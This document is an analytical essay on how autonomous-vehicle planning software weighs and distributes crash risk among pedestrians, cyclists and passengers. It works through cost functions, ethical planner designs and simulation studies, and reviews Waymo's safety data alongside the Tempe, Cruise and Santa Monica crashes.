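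| Speed (km/h) | Shortest distance for getting around (m) | Shortest distance for stopping (m) | Impact speed if the car only brakes (km/h) | Chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.7 | 6.0 | no range | no range |
| 50 | 12.4 | 14.8 | 23 | 0.3% |
| 60 | 15.2 | 20.7 | 34 | 1% |
| 80 | 20.8 | 35.3 | 55 | 14% |
| 100 | 26.5 | 53.8 | 75 | 67% |

Below about 37 km/h, a car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop is also too close to swerve around them. At 50 km/h, the range in which it can swerve but not stop is only 2.5 meters long, and the car crosses it in less than 0.2 seconds. Someone in that range would very probably survive if the car braked without swerving. The choice becomes a matter of life and death at around 80 km/h, where the range runs from 21 to 35 meters ahead of the car. At 100 km/h it runs from 26 to 54 meters. Roads with such speeds usually have few people on foot,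 and a second pedestrian in the path of the swerve must be rarer still.

These limits depend on the assumptions. A delay of 0.5 seconds would shift the range at 80 km/h out to between 27 and 42 meters without lengthening it. If the steering responded 0.2 seconds later than the brakes, the range at 50 km/h would shrink to about 1.2 meters. With half the grip, that range would run from 17 to 27 meters, and a car braking in a straight line would hit the person at up to 32 km/h.

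How far the car has to move sideways matters most in towns. If two people are side by side in its lane, moving half a meter may change which of them it hits. At 50 km/h the range then starts at 8 meters instead of 12.4, and the car could hit either person at up to about 38 km/h. An impact at that speed has a 2 percent chance of killing an average adult and a 28 percent chance of causing at least a serious injury.

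## How planning software weighs one person's risk against another's

The planning software chooses a car's position in its lane by giving each possible trajectory a number called a cost. The engineers who decide how to calculate that cost also decide how much danger each person near the car will face.

### How a planner chooses a trajectory

Designs differ, but a common kind of planner repeats these steps many times a second:

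1. It generates a set of candidate trajectories that the car could physically follow.
2. It predicts where other road users may be over the next few seconds, and how probable each position is.
3. It calculates a cost for every candidate.
4. The car starts to follow the cheapest one, and the planner begins again with fresh sensor data.

The formula in step 3 is the cost function. It usually adds up separate costs for danger, discomfort and lost time, each multiplied by a weight:

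*J* = *w*₁ × danger + *w*₂ × discomfort + *w*₃ × lost time

Slowing down to pass a cyclist reduces the danger but takes more time. The weights that the planning software gives to danger and lost time determine how much the car slows down. An engineer may set these weights just to make the ride feel natural, but a low weight on danger means cyclists bear more risk so that passengers arrive sooner.

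Noah Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) gives two official American values that planning software could use to weigh risk against delay. The Department of Transportation recommended valuing the prevention of one death at $9.4 million and an hour of a traveler's time at $13.30. A planner that used both values would delay one passenger by ten seconds only if the delay reduced the risk of a death by at least four in a billion.

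Goodall also reproduces a table from a patent that Google obtained in 2015. In the patent's example, a driverless car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic light, and the car could move into the left lane for a better view. The penalty for each bad outcome is its magnitude multiplied by its probability.

| Bad outcome of moving left | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
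| The large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses its present view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses its present view | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

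The four collision penalties total 6.5, so if the car plans to turn right, the inconvenience counts more than seven times as much as all the danger combined. On this scale, hitting a pedestrian is as bad as spoiling 2,000 right turns, and 20 times as bad as being hit by the truck. Goodall warns that these values are only examples and that a real car might never use them. But any car that made decisions this way would need penalties of some kind, and they would determine how much danger to a pedestrian it would accept for a better view of a traffic light.

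### Goodall's case for risk management

Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, thinks the ethics of driverless cars covers much more than trolley cases, though critics often dismiss the subject because drivers hardly ever face one. The software constantly controls where the car sits in its lane, how much room it gives a pedestrian and how closely it follows the vehicle ahead. Each choice carries some risk of a crash. When the same software drives many cars, even a slight imbalance in risk affects who gets hurt.

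Another Google patent, from 2014, describes a driverless car in the middle lane of a freeway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The driverless car moves away from the truck and closer to the small car. Goodall presumes that this improves safety overall, because a crash with the small car would be less severe. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) cites the same patent as an example of a car minimizing the risk to itself. Both aims lead to the same position in the lane, so an observer couldn't tell which one the designers had. Either way, the small car's driver bears extra risk without having agreed to it.

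Goodall proposes that designers treat such choices as risk management by estimating the probability and severity of each outcome and deciding openly how to share the danger. In one of his examples, a car's software estimates a 90 percent chance that it has detected a pedestrian on the sidewalk, a 70 percent chance that she will run into the road if she is there, and a 98 percent chance that the car's blind spot is clear. The chance that a pedestrian is there and will run out is therefore 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, while the chance that a vehicle is in the blind spot is 0.02. If a collision followed in either case, changing lanes would carry less risk unless hitting the vehicle did more than about 31 times as much harm as hitting the pedestrian.

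This method always recommends an action, unlike Allen, Wallach and Smit's hard constraint against harming anyone. A strict ranking of duties can also produce bad decisions. Goodall considers a car that must avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. It might accelerate for a 1 percent chance of avoiding another vehicle, even if braking would lead to a much milder crash.

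Goodall does not think minimizing risk is enough. A car that must hit one of two motorcyclists would do less harm by hitting the one wearing a helmet, but this seems to penalize him for being careful. If a car keeps a longer distance behind vehicles that do unusual damage in a crash, more of its crashes may be with small, cheap cars, whose owners tend to be poorer. Goodall also objects to using the value of a statistical life when death is nearly certain. Multiplying probability by harm makes one certain death equal to a 1 percent risk of death for each of 100 people. He suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely, which would make the certain death worse. These objections concern how risk is distributed among individuals, which is not captured by adding up everyone's risk.

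### Four rules for sharing risk

Write *p* for the probability that a person is in a collision and *H* for the harm expected if it happens, from 0 for none to 1 for the greatest possible. Each person's risk is *R* = *p* × *H*. Four rules then compare trajectories:

- **Least total risk:** choose the trajectory with the smallest sum of everyone's risks, Σ*R*ᵢ.
- **Maximin:** choose the one with the smallest highest individual risk, max *R*ᵢ.
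- **Equal risk:** choose the one with the smallest sum of differences between people, Σ|*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| over all pairs.
- **Cap:** reject any trajectory that puts someone's risk above a limit *R*ₘₐₓ.

Suppose a car with one passenger is approaching a pedestrian at the edge of a narrow road, with a concrete barrier on the other side. Trajectory A keeps to the middle of the road, while trajectory B moves away from the pedestrian and closer to the barrier. The probabilities are much higher than in ordinary driving, to keep the arithmetic simple.

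| | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's risk | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03 |
| Passenger's risk | 0 | 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 |
| Total | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Highest individual risk | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0 |

Least total risk picks A. Maximin and equal risk pick B, and a cap of 0.04 forbids A.

The result depends on the harm estimates as well as on the rule. If the harm to the pedestrian were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the total risk would be 0.08 for A and 0.078 for B, so the least-total-risk rule would also pick B. The two totals are equal when the harm is 0.75. An engineer who revised the harm model could change who bears the danger without changing the rule.

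Each rule fails in some cases. The equal-risk rule ignores how high the risks are. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that it ranks two certain deaths above a 1 percent chance that one person suffers a trivial injury, because the two people who die face equal risk. Maximin depends only on the risk to the worst-off person, so it would impose a risk of 0.049 on each of a thousand people to spare one person a risk of 0.05. A cap on risk doesn't rank the trajectories that satisfy it, and if every trajectory exceeds it, the planner needs another rule. A cap of zero would rule out driving altogether, since any driving carries some risk.

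Geisslinger and colleagues also applied the first three rules to the trolley case, setting every probability and every harm at 1. Least total risk gives 1 for killing one person and 5 for killing five, so it sends the vehicle toward the one. Maximin gives a tie, because the worst-off person dies either way. By their count, which covers only the six people on the tracks, equal risk also ties, at 5 for both options. Adding one passenger whom neither option endangers changes the sums to 6 and 10, so equal risk then favors killing the one.

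### A planner that combines the rules

In 2021 Geisslinger and colleagues proposed a weighted sum of three principles: least total risk, equal risk and maximin. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp implemented this in working software in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), adding a cap on risk and a discount for responsibility.

Their harm model starts with how much a collision would change each party's speed. For a party of mass *m*₁ and speed *v*₁ that collides with another at an angle *α*, the change is

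Δ*v*₁ = *m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂) × √(*v*₁² + *v*₂² − 2*v*₁*v*₂ cos *α*)

If a 1,500 kg car doing 50 km/h hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. A second formula, which the researchers fitted to American crash data, converts this change into a probability of serious injury, which is the harm score. The formula has separate versions for people inside and outside vehicles.

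The model leaves out property damage, as well as age, sex and other personal traits, whose use ethics commissions and many legal systems restrict. Geisslinger and colleagues did not want to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, but they did so in effect by using a score based on the chance of serious injury or worse, which counts the two alike.

The planner combines the principles as follows:

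*J*ᵣᵢₛₖ = *w*₁ × average risk + *w*₂ × average difference + *w*₃ × (greatest harm)^*γ* − *w*₁ × responsibility discount

Unlike the version of maximin above, its version considers only the greatest harm that anyone could suffer and ignores the probability. The exponent *γ*, which is at least 1, is meant to reduce this term's influence. In the example, the pedestrian would suffer a harm of 0.5 on either trajectory, so this version gives a tie. The average risk is 0.025 for A and 0.03 for B, and the difference in risk is 0.05 for A and 0 for B. Leaving responsibility aside, the planner picks A only if *w*₁ is more than ten times *w*₂. With equal weights, it picks B.

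Ignoring probability can produce strange results, as Geisslinger and colleagues noted in 2021. Suppose one option carries a 1 percent chance of a harm of 1 to one person, and the other a certain harm of 0.99 to everyone in a crowd. Maximin applied to harm picks the second option, however large the crowd, because 0.99 is less than 1. Maximin applied to risk, which is harm multiplied by probability, picks the first, because 0.01 is less than 0.99.

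The responsibility discount reduces how much the planner counts the risk to people who caused the danger. A pedestrian who crosses against a red light might have a responsibility of 0.5, so only half of her risk would count toward the total. The planner always assigns motor vehicles a small responsibility because of their mass. Geisslinger and colleagues hope the discount will also deter people from stepping in front of driverless cars that they expect to stop. They admit that the software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

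The formula for the discount, as printed, seems to contain a mistake: the total risk is divided by the number of people, but the discount isn't. With two people, one of whom has a responsibility of 0.6, that person's risk is multiplied by 0.5 − 0.6, or −0.1, so increasing it would lower this part of the cost. This contradicts the stated aim that the software should never try to raise a responsible person's risk without benefit. Dividing the discount by the number of people as well would fix this.

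The planner sorts trajectories by whether they exceed the cap before it calculates their costs. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the cap and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however much time it loses. If no trajectory is acceptable, the planner ignores comfort and progress and minimizes the risk cost alone. Geisslinger and colleagues give no value for the cap and leave it to society to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility.

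### How the planner performed in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran three planners through 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenes. Their ethical planner weighted all its principles equally, a selfish one minimized only the car's own risk, and a standard one did not consider risk. They compared the 100 highest risks that each group of road users faced. The car faced about as much risk with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, while people outside it, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced significantly less.

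The simulated crashes gave weaker support. The ethical and selfish planners did similar harm to people outside the car, which Geisslinger and colleagues attributed to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of crashes. IEAI, the institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, mentioned only the difference in risk when it publicized the work. In its announcement, the university called the planner the first ethical algorithm to distribute risk fairly instead of making an either/or choice (TUM, 2023).

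Other road users in these scenarios followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. Testing the responsibility discount was therefore pointless, since nobody could learn to behave better. The risk estimates also accounted only for uncertainty about where other people would go next, not for the chance that the sensors had missed someone.

Even those predictions may have been poor. They came from a neural network called WaleNet, and researchers who used it in a later study found that it often predicted physically impossible movements with too much confidence. If the predicted probability that a pedestrian will step out is wrong, the planner will distribute risk wrongly even if its rules are fair.

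Other papers have developed the approach further. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) keeps the comparison of risks and tries to improve the prediction network. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes software that learns to drive by trial and error. In one simulation, the software followed a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic and kept the risk to others lower than the programs it was compared with.

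Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticized the ethical foundations of Geisslinger and colleagues' work. According to a later summary, they argued that Geisslinger and colleagues took some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. They do so in the worked example, where least total risk and equal risk lead to different trajectories. Combining the principles in a weighted sum always produces an answer, but someone still has to justify the weights.

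### Risk from the other person's position

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), the study that found the faults in WaleNet, also questions whose risk a planner should estimate. It argues that two road users can face different risks from the same encounter, because a collision may hurt one of them more or because one may know less about what the other will do. For example, a driverless car passing through another driver's blind spot may have planned its exact path, while the other driver has no idea that it is there.

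One planner calculates, for each nearby road user, the risk to the car and the risk to that road user. The calculation includes how uncertain the road user is likely to be about the car's movements. The planner can then minimize the car's risk (the egoistic setting), everyone else's (altruistic) or the average of the two (collective), while trying to follow the car's route at the desired speed.

Tolksdorf and colleagues tested these settings in 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at a T-junction, 71 with merging traffic and 65 from recordings of an American highway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic setting and three times with each of the other two settings, using low, moderate and high uncertainty on the part of other road users. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one reduced the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent and increased the car's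 own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 percent.

The altruistic setting did worst overall because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently protecting others much better than the collective setting did. At the T-junction with high uncertainty, the altruistic car was also slower, covering an average of 46 meters per scenario while the collective and egoistic cars each covered about 52. In the merging scenarios with low uncertainty, the collective car traveled slightly farther than the egoistic one because it could take smaller gaps when others knew what to expect.

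These percentages refer to estimated risk, not to crashes or injuries. The other vehicles again followed fixed paths, so their drivers' uncertainty about what the car would do could never make them brake or swerve. The researchers also set the uncertainty by hand, because models of what other people expect a car to do are still at an early stage. Part of the reported improvement may therefore be that the car would seem less dangerous to others. In real traffic, that would probably prevent some crashes, but this experiment could not show how many.

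The collective setting is also closer to the older rules than its name suggests. Apart from a scaling factor, it adds the car's risks to everyone else's, so it is a way of minimizing total risk. It happened to spread the danger more evenly in these scenarios, but the formula still allows it to concentrate the danger on one person when that lowers the sum.

### Training a car on human judgments

Engineers could have software learn the weights from people's moral judgments instead of choosing the weights themselves. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Ethical Decision Head*, using 200 imaginary scenarios in which a car can no longer avoid a collision by braking. Their program, also called the Ethical Decision Head, takes over from the ordinary driving software at that point. It receives 40 numbers that describe the scene, including the car's speed and how many pedestrians are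 in each direction, and then keeps the car on course or swerves it left or right.

Two people with no formal training in the relevant ethical theories compared pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethical. A reward model learned to give each outcome a score *S* that fitted their answers, on the assumption that

chance of preferring A to B = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*S*ᴬ − *S*ᴮ))

If A's score is higher by 1, for example, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73 percent of the time. The researchers then trained the driving program on the scenarios to maximize a reward that gave 70 percent of the weight to this learned score and 30 percent to safety rules they had written.

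Mbrice and colleagues compared the program's choices with a written rule that always picks the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties. The choices matched the rule in only 17 of 40 test scenarios (42.5 percent). When they removed the human judgments and trained the program directly on a reward from the simulated environment, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 percent. They also trained a version on a rule they called Kantian, under which the car always stays on course. That version succeeded only because the answer never changed, so they used it to check that the training worked.

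Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the human raters preferred self-sacrifice, or leaving things alone, to redirecting harm toward fewer people, and that the program learned this preference faithfully. But the program may instead have learned badly from too little data, which would explain the results at least as well. Swerving left was the correct answer in 100 of the 200 scenarios, yet the program trained on human judgments never did it, although it often swerved right. A general reluctance to swerve would have affected both directions. Mbrice and colleagues themselves describe the reward model as overfitting to noise in the human preferences.

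The two accuracy figures may not be comparable either. With 40 scenarios, 36 correct answers make 90 percent and 37 make 92.5, so the 90.3 percent must come from some other measurement. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that two raters can't represent the public and that they kept no statistics on agreement among the people who applied the written rules.

Another problem is that the program's list of actions leaves out braking. The program takes over when braking can't prevent a collision, but braking could still soften the impact. Leaving it out makes the scenarios more like the trolley case and less like driving.

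### When nobody can read the costs

The Ethical Decision Head receives a description of the scene from other software, whereas in a car that learns to drive end to end, a neural network turns camera images and other sensor data directly into a trajectory or driving commands. It typically learns much of this from recordings of human drivers. Any trade-off between a cyclist's risk and a passenger's time is spread across millions of numbers learned in training, so no line of code states it and engineers can't adjust it by changing one weight.

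When software learns from recordings, its values also come from the recorded drivers. Geisslinger and colleagues repeat a warning by Amitai and Oren Etzioni that observing people teaches a car what is common, not what is ethical. If the drivers in the recordings usually pass too close to cyclists, the network will probably do the same. And since emergencies are rare, the recordings contain few of the situations that most resemble a trolley case.

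Goodall argued for explicit risk management mainly because investigators could look up the car's calculations after a crash and trace why it acted as it did. With an end-to-end system, they could look up what the sensors recorded and what the car did, but they would have to infer its priorities from its behavior. They could show the system the same street repeatedly, moving only the cyclist, and measure how much room the car leaves each time. These tests would show how the car treats cyclists on that street, but perhaps not in an emergency that the tests left out.

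A cap on each person's risk is easier to preserve than the other rules, because a separate program could estimate those risks and reject any trajectory the network proposes that exceeds the limit. That program would need its own predictions of where people will go. A neural network also supplied the predictions in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, so their claim that this kind of design avoids black-box behavior is only partly true. Investigators could see how the planner weighed a pedestrian's risk, but they could not fully explain why the network predicted that she would stay on the sidewalk.

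Companies' published statements reveal little about how their cars weigh risk, and a company may patent a method without using it. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a 2016 magazine report that Mercedes-Benz would program its driverless cars to put the people inside before pedestrians. In the worked example, such a car would choose A even if the pedestrian's risk under A were ten times as high. Even a much weaker preference for passengers could shift danger onto people who don't benefit from the trip.

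That conflict disappears when nobody is on board, as in the delivery vehicles that the American company Nuro has built without seats. If the car in the worked example carried only groceries, moving toward the barrier would reduce the total risk from 0.05 to 0.03 without endangering anyone else. B would then be the choice under both least total risk and maximin, and it would fall within the cap of 0.04. If the barrier were an oncoming car instead, its occupants would take the passenger's place in the calculation, and the rules could conflict again.

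## What crash records show about life-or-death choices

People who build driverless cars often say that their cars will never face a trolley case. David Twohig, a former manager at Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, made this claim in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026). He said that journalists and philosophers discuss whether a car should save a mother and her child or a group of ten people, but engineers don't. He argued that a driverless car must never get into such a situation, because engineers design it not to and it never reacts too late, as a human might. Volvo Autonomous Solutions also disputes that these dilemmas are realistic.

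Twohig's argument combines a design aim, which few people would object to, with two predictions. The first, that the car never reacts too late, is fairly easy to test, and Waymo's own research already counts against it. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software driving one of the vehicles. On its safety page, Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, but only 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The second prediction, that the car never has to choose who gets hurt, is harder to test because many unavoidable collisions leave no choice between people.

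### Injury rates for robotaxis

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table gives the number of vehicles in each kind of crash per million miles.

| Kind of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone died or had a serious injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
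| Someone reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo made this comparison itself, counting its own crashes from the reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, weighted toward the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most. They leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little to compare. Waymo raised the human rate in the second row because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes never reach the police. It did not adjust the other two rows, which probably makes human drivers look a little safer there than they are.

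Other researchers can repeat the calculation, since Waymo publishes the data. David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety praised this openness and hoped other companies would follow. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reported that some safety advocates still considered the data incomplete. The insurer Swiss Re provided a partial check by working with Waymo to compare claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 percent fewer than recent models.

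Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough to detect a difference. The first row of the table is based on about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. That is a small count, but even 10 would be far below 58. Waymo's cars were also in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, when 93 were expected.

About half of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes were rear-end collisions, in which the car that gets hit usually has few options. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report of a June 2026 collision in Scottsdale, Arizona, where a speeding SUV crossed two lanes and hit a Waymo car from behind as it waited at a red light. The SUV's driver was seriously hurt. In a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including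 an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others.

The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and people looking at their phones. A driverless car could easily beat it and still have crashes that a careful driver would have avoided. To judge a single crash, investigators need to estimate what a careful driver would have done.

### How the Reference Driver works

Waymo has built several models to make that estimate. An older one, NIEON, represents a sober driver who is looking at the danger, and mainly estimates when that driver would react. Waymo (2026) introduced a successor, the Reference Driver, which also estimates whether the driver would brake, swerve or do both. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) explain how the Reference Driver works in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Four of the seven researchers work at Waymo and three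 at Delft University of Technology.

The model repeats these steps five times a second:

1. It estimates the other vehicle's distance and speed from how big the vehicle looks and how quickly it seems to grow. If the growth is too slow for a human eye to notice, the model doesn't notice it either.
2. It predicts many paths the other vehicle might take. It assumes at first that the vehicle will obey the traffic rules, but drops this assumption once the vehicle breaks one.
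3. It compares the likely results of its present plan with the best results it could hope for. The gap between them is its "surprise".
4. It adds the new surprise to the running total. When the total reaches a threshold, it tries out new combinations of braking and steering and adopts the best one it finds.

If *ε* is the surprise at one step, the running total *E* grows like this:

*E*ₜ = *E*ₜ₋₁ + *λε*ₜ

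The model makes a new plan when *E* reaches 1. Schumann and colleagues set *λ* at about 1.1 millionths, so a surprise of 300,000 at every step would add about 0.34 to *E* each time and trigger a new plan after three steps, or 0.6 seconds. A bigger surprise produces a faster reaction, as it does in people. In one simulation, a car ahead braked suddenly at 54 km/h. The model began to brake after 1.4 seconds, having taken 0.6 seconds to detect the change, 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 seconds to switch pedals.

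Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand until it behaved like people when a car ahead braked and when an oncoming car drifted into the driver's lane. They then tested it without further changes on a third situation, in which a car turned right at a junction without giving way. Its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator, and it crashed in mostly the same circumstances.

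That similarity makes the model realistic, but it also makes it a lenient standard for driverless cars. When the oncoming car headed straight at the driver, most people in the simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82 percent of its runs. When the model could consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52 percent. So a driverless car could match the Reference Driver in this situation and still have a crash that a faster planner would have avoided.

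In another version, the model predicted the oncoming car's path without any uncertainty. It swerved earlier and avoided every collision with it. Schumann and colleagues point out that this was the better strategy only in hindsight, since the oncoming car might have turned back into its own lane and met the swerving driver there. Trolley cases leave out this doubt because they specify what is on each track.

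The model also ranks outcomes by assigning a penalty of 15,000 to leaving the road, 10,000 to a collision at 36 km/h and 1,000 to driving in the opposite lane. Schumann and colleagues chose these values to imitate drivers and did not claim that drivers should have them. All three situations involved only one other vehicle, so the experiments did not test how people choose between two possible victims.

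### Tempe: a failure to recognize a pedestrian

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would continue across the road. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to expect pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

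The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at that point so that false alarms would not cause hard braking. The car began to slow only in the last 0.2 seconds and hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The safety driver, who was there to prevent such crashes, had been streaming a television show on her phone.

The car had time to stop without endangering anyone else. Even if it had started to respond only 1.2 seconds before impact and then braked hard after a 0.2-second delay, it would have hit Herzberg at about 20 mph. Most pedestrians survive an impact at that speed.

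Uber's one-second pause before braking involved a trade-off between people, although the crash was not a trolley-style dilemma. Sudden braking for a false alarm can hurt the people in the car or cause a rear-end crash. Uber reduced those risks with the pause and accepted more danger to anyone who really was in the road. Its engineers made this choice before the test and relied on a human to compensate, but that person was distracted.

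### San Francisco: a fallback routine in the wrong place

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven vehicle hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked but ran into her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph.

The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. After a side impact, the car was supposed to pull over so that it would not block traffic. Pulling over is usually sensible, because another vehicle might hit a car stopped in the road. But it is dangerous when someone is under the wheels, and the software did not register that anyone was there.

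The car had very little time to react before the first impact, but once it had stopped, it could wait for a human to check the camera images before moving again. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars and changed how they responded after a crash. Engineers had months to weigh the danger of leaving a car standing in traffic against the danger of moving it with a person underneath, which can be a trolley-style dilemma.

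### Santa Monica: a child between parked and waiting cars

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reports that the car had just dropped off a passenger and was empty. Early accounts, such as the Fox News article *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck*, said the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV.

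Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarizes the NTSB's preliminary findings, which differ slightly. Five vehicles were waiting at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle in front. The Waymo car was traveling at 17 mph. It braked and hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb. The NTSB describes her injuries as minor and has not yet determined the probable cause of the crash.

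Waymo said the car had slowed to 6 mph when it hit the child. Thubron reported in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* that Waymo also said a peer-reviewed model showed a fully attentive human hitting her at about 14 mph. Waymo made this claim months before the Reference Driver paper appeared, so the model was probably NIEON. The Reference Driver might not settle how an attentive human would have done either, because Schumann and colleagues say it still needs a way to represent how people notice something moving across their path, such as a pedestrian stepping into the street.

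The difference between 6 and 14 mph comes from braking slightly earlier. If both drivers braked at 8 m/s², Waymo's car braked for about 3.2 meters and the imaginary human driver for about 1.2 meters. At 17 mph, a car covers those extra 2 meters in just over a quarter of a second.

A slightly lower starting speed would have helped even more. Braking equally hard over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Waymo's car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, a reduction of 17² − 6² = 253. For a car starting at 15 mph, the square of the speed is only 225, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it before it reached her. This ignores the time brakes take to reach full force, but the slower car would also have had a little more distance left when it began to brake.

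Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argued that the car was probably exceeding a school-zone limit of 15 mph just before the crash. The arithmetic holds whether or not that limit applied at the exact spot. But Riggs, who directs a program on driverless vehicles at the University of San Francisco, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many human drivers in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl much more.

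*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), a test of Waymo's software against NIEON, distinguishes the skill of staying out of a conflict from that of avoiding a collision once the conflict has begun. Waymo's comparison with an attentive human covers only the second skill, because it puts the human in the same situation as the car. But a careful driver might have gone more slowly past a line of cars outside a school. NHTSA (2026) noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and its investigators are asking whether the car was cautious enough.

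This case contradicts the claim that a driverless car never reacts too late, though it does not show a choice between victims. The published accounts describe one child in front of an empty car, and braking was the obvious response.

### Looking for a choice between victims

There is no known case in which a driverless car had to hit one person or another and its software decided which. That supports Twohig's view that such choices are rare, but it does not show that they never happen, partly because even 271 million miles is a small sample of all driving.

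Even if someone had checked all 271.3 million of Waymo's miles and found no such choice, by a standard statistical rule the true rate could still be as high as 3 in that distance, or about one in 90 million miles. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. If driverless cars did all of that driving under similar conditions, that rate would mean about 35,000 such choices a year. The real number may be far lower, but Waymo's mileage alone can't rule out thousands. Keeling's defense of trolley cases does not depend on their being common.

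Nobody outside the companies can check every mile, because the public reports cover only certain crashes. If a car swerves around one person and narrowly misses another, there may be nothing to report. Waymo's published rates may also omit a swerve that causes someone else to crash, because they exclude crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. This applies even when Waymo had to report the crash because its car may have contributed. The exclusion is fair in that police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that were not touched. But it means the rates could omit a crash in which a car protected one person by forcing a cyclist off the road.

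The reports also give little information about what else the vehicles could have done. The Scottsdale report describes how the vehicles moved, but the exact date and street names are blacked out. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* summarizes a more complicated crash in Los Angeles on July 26, 2026. A car hit a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and struck the front of a Waymo car with two passengers. If the Waymo car had room to swerve, doing so might have protected its passengers but endangered someone beside the road. The summary doesn't show whether it had that option.

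To tell whether a crash involved a choice between victims, investigators would need the trajectories that the planner evaluated and the risks it assigned to each person. Without this information, such a choice might look like an ordinary crash, especially if the car only moved half a meter within its lane. Regulators could ask companies to save this information after near misses as well as crashes.

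### One fault in every car

A single car's crash record also misses problems that appear only when many cars run the same software. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Thubron reports that Waymo's cars treated the junctions as four-way stops, which is the normal rule, but clusters of them stopped moving and blocked streets. Waymo suspended its service.

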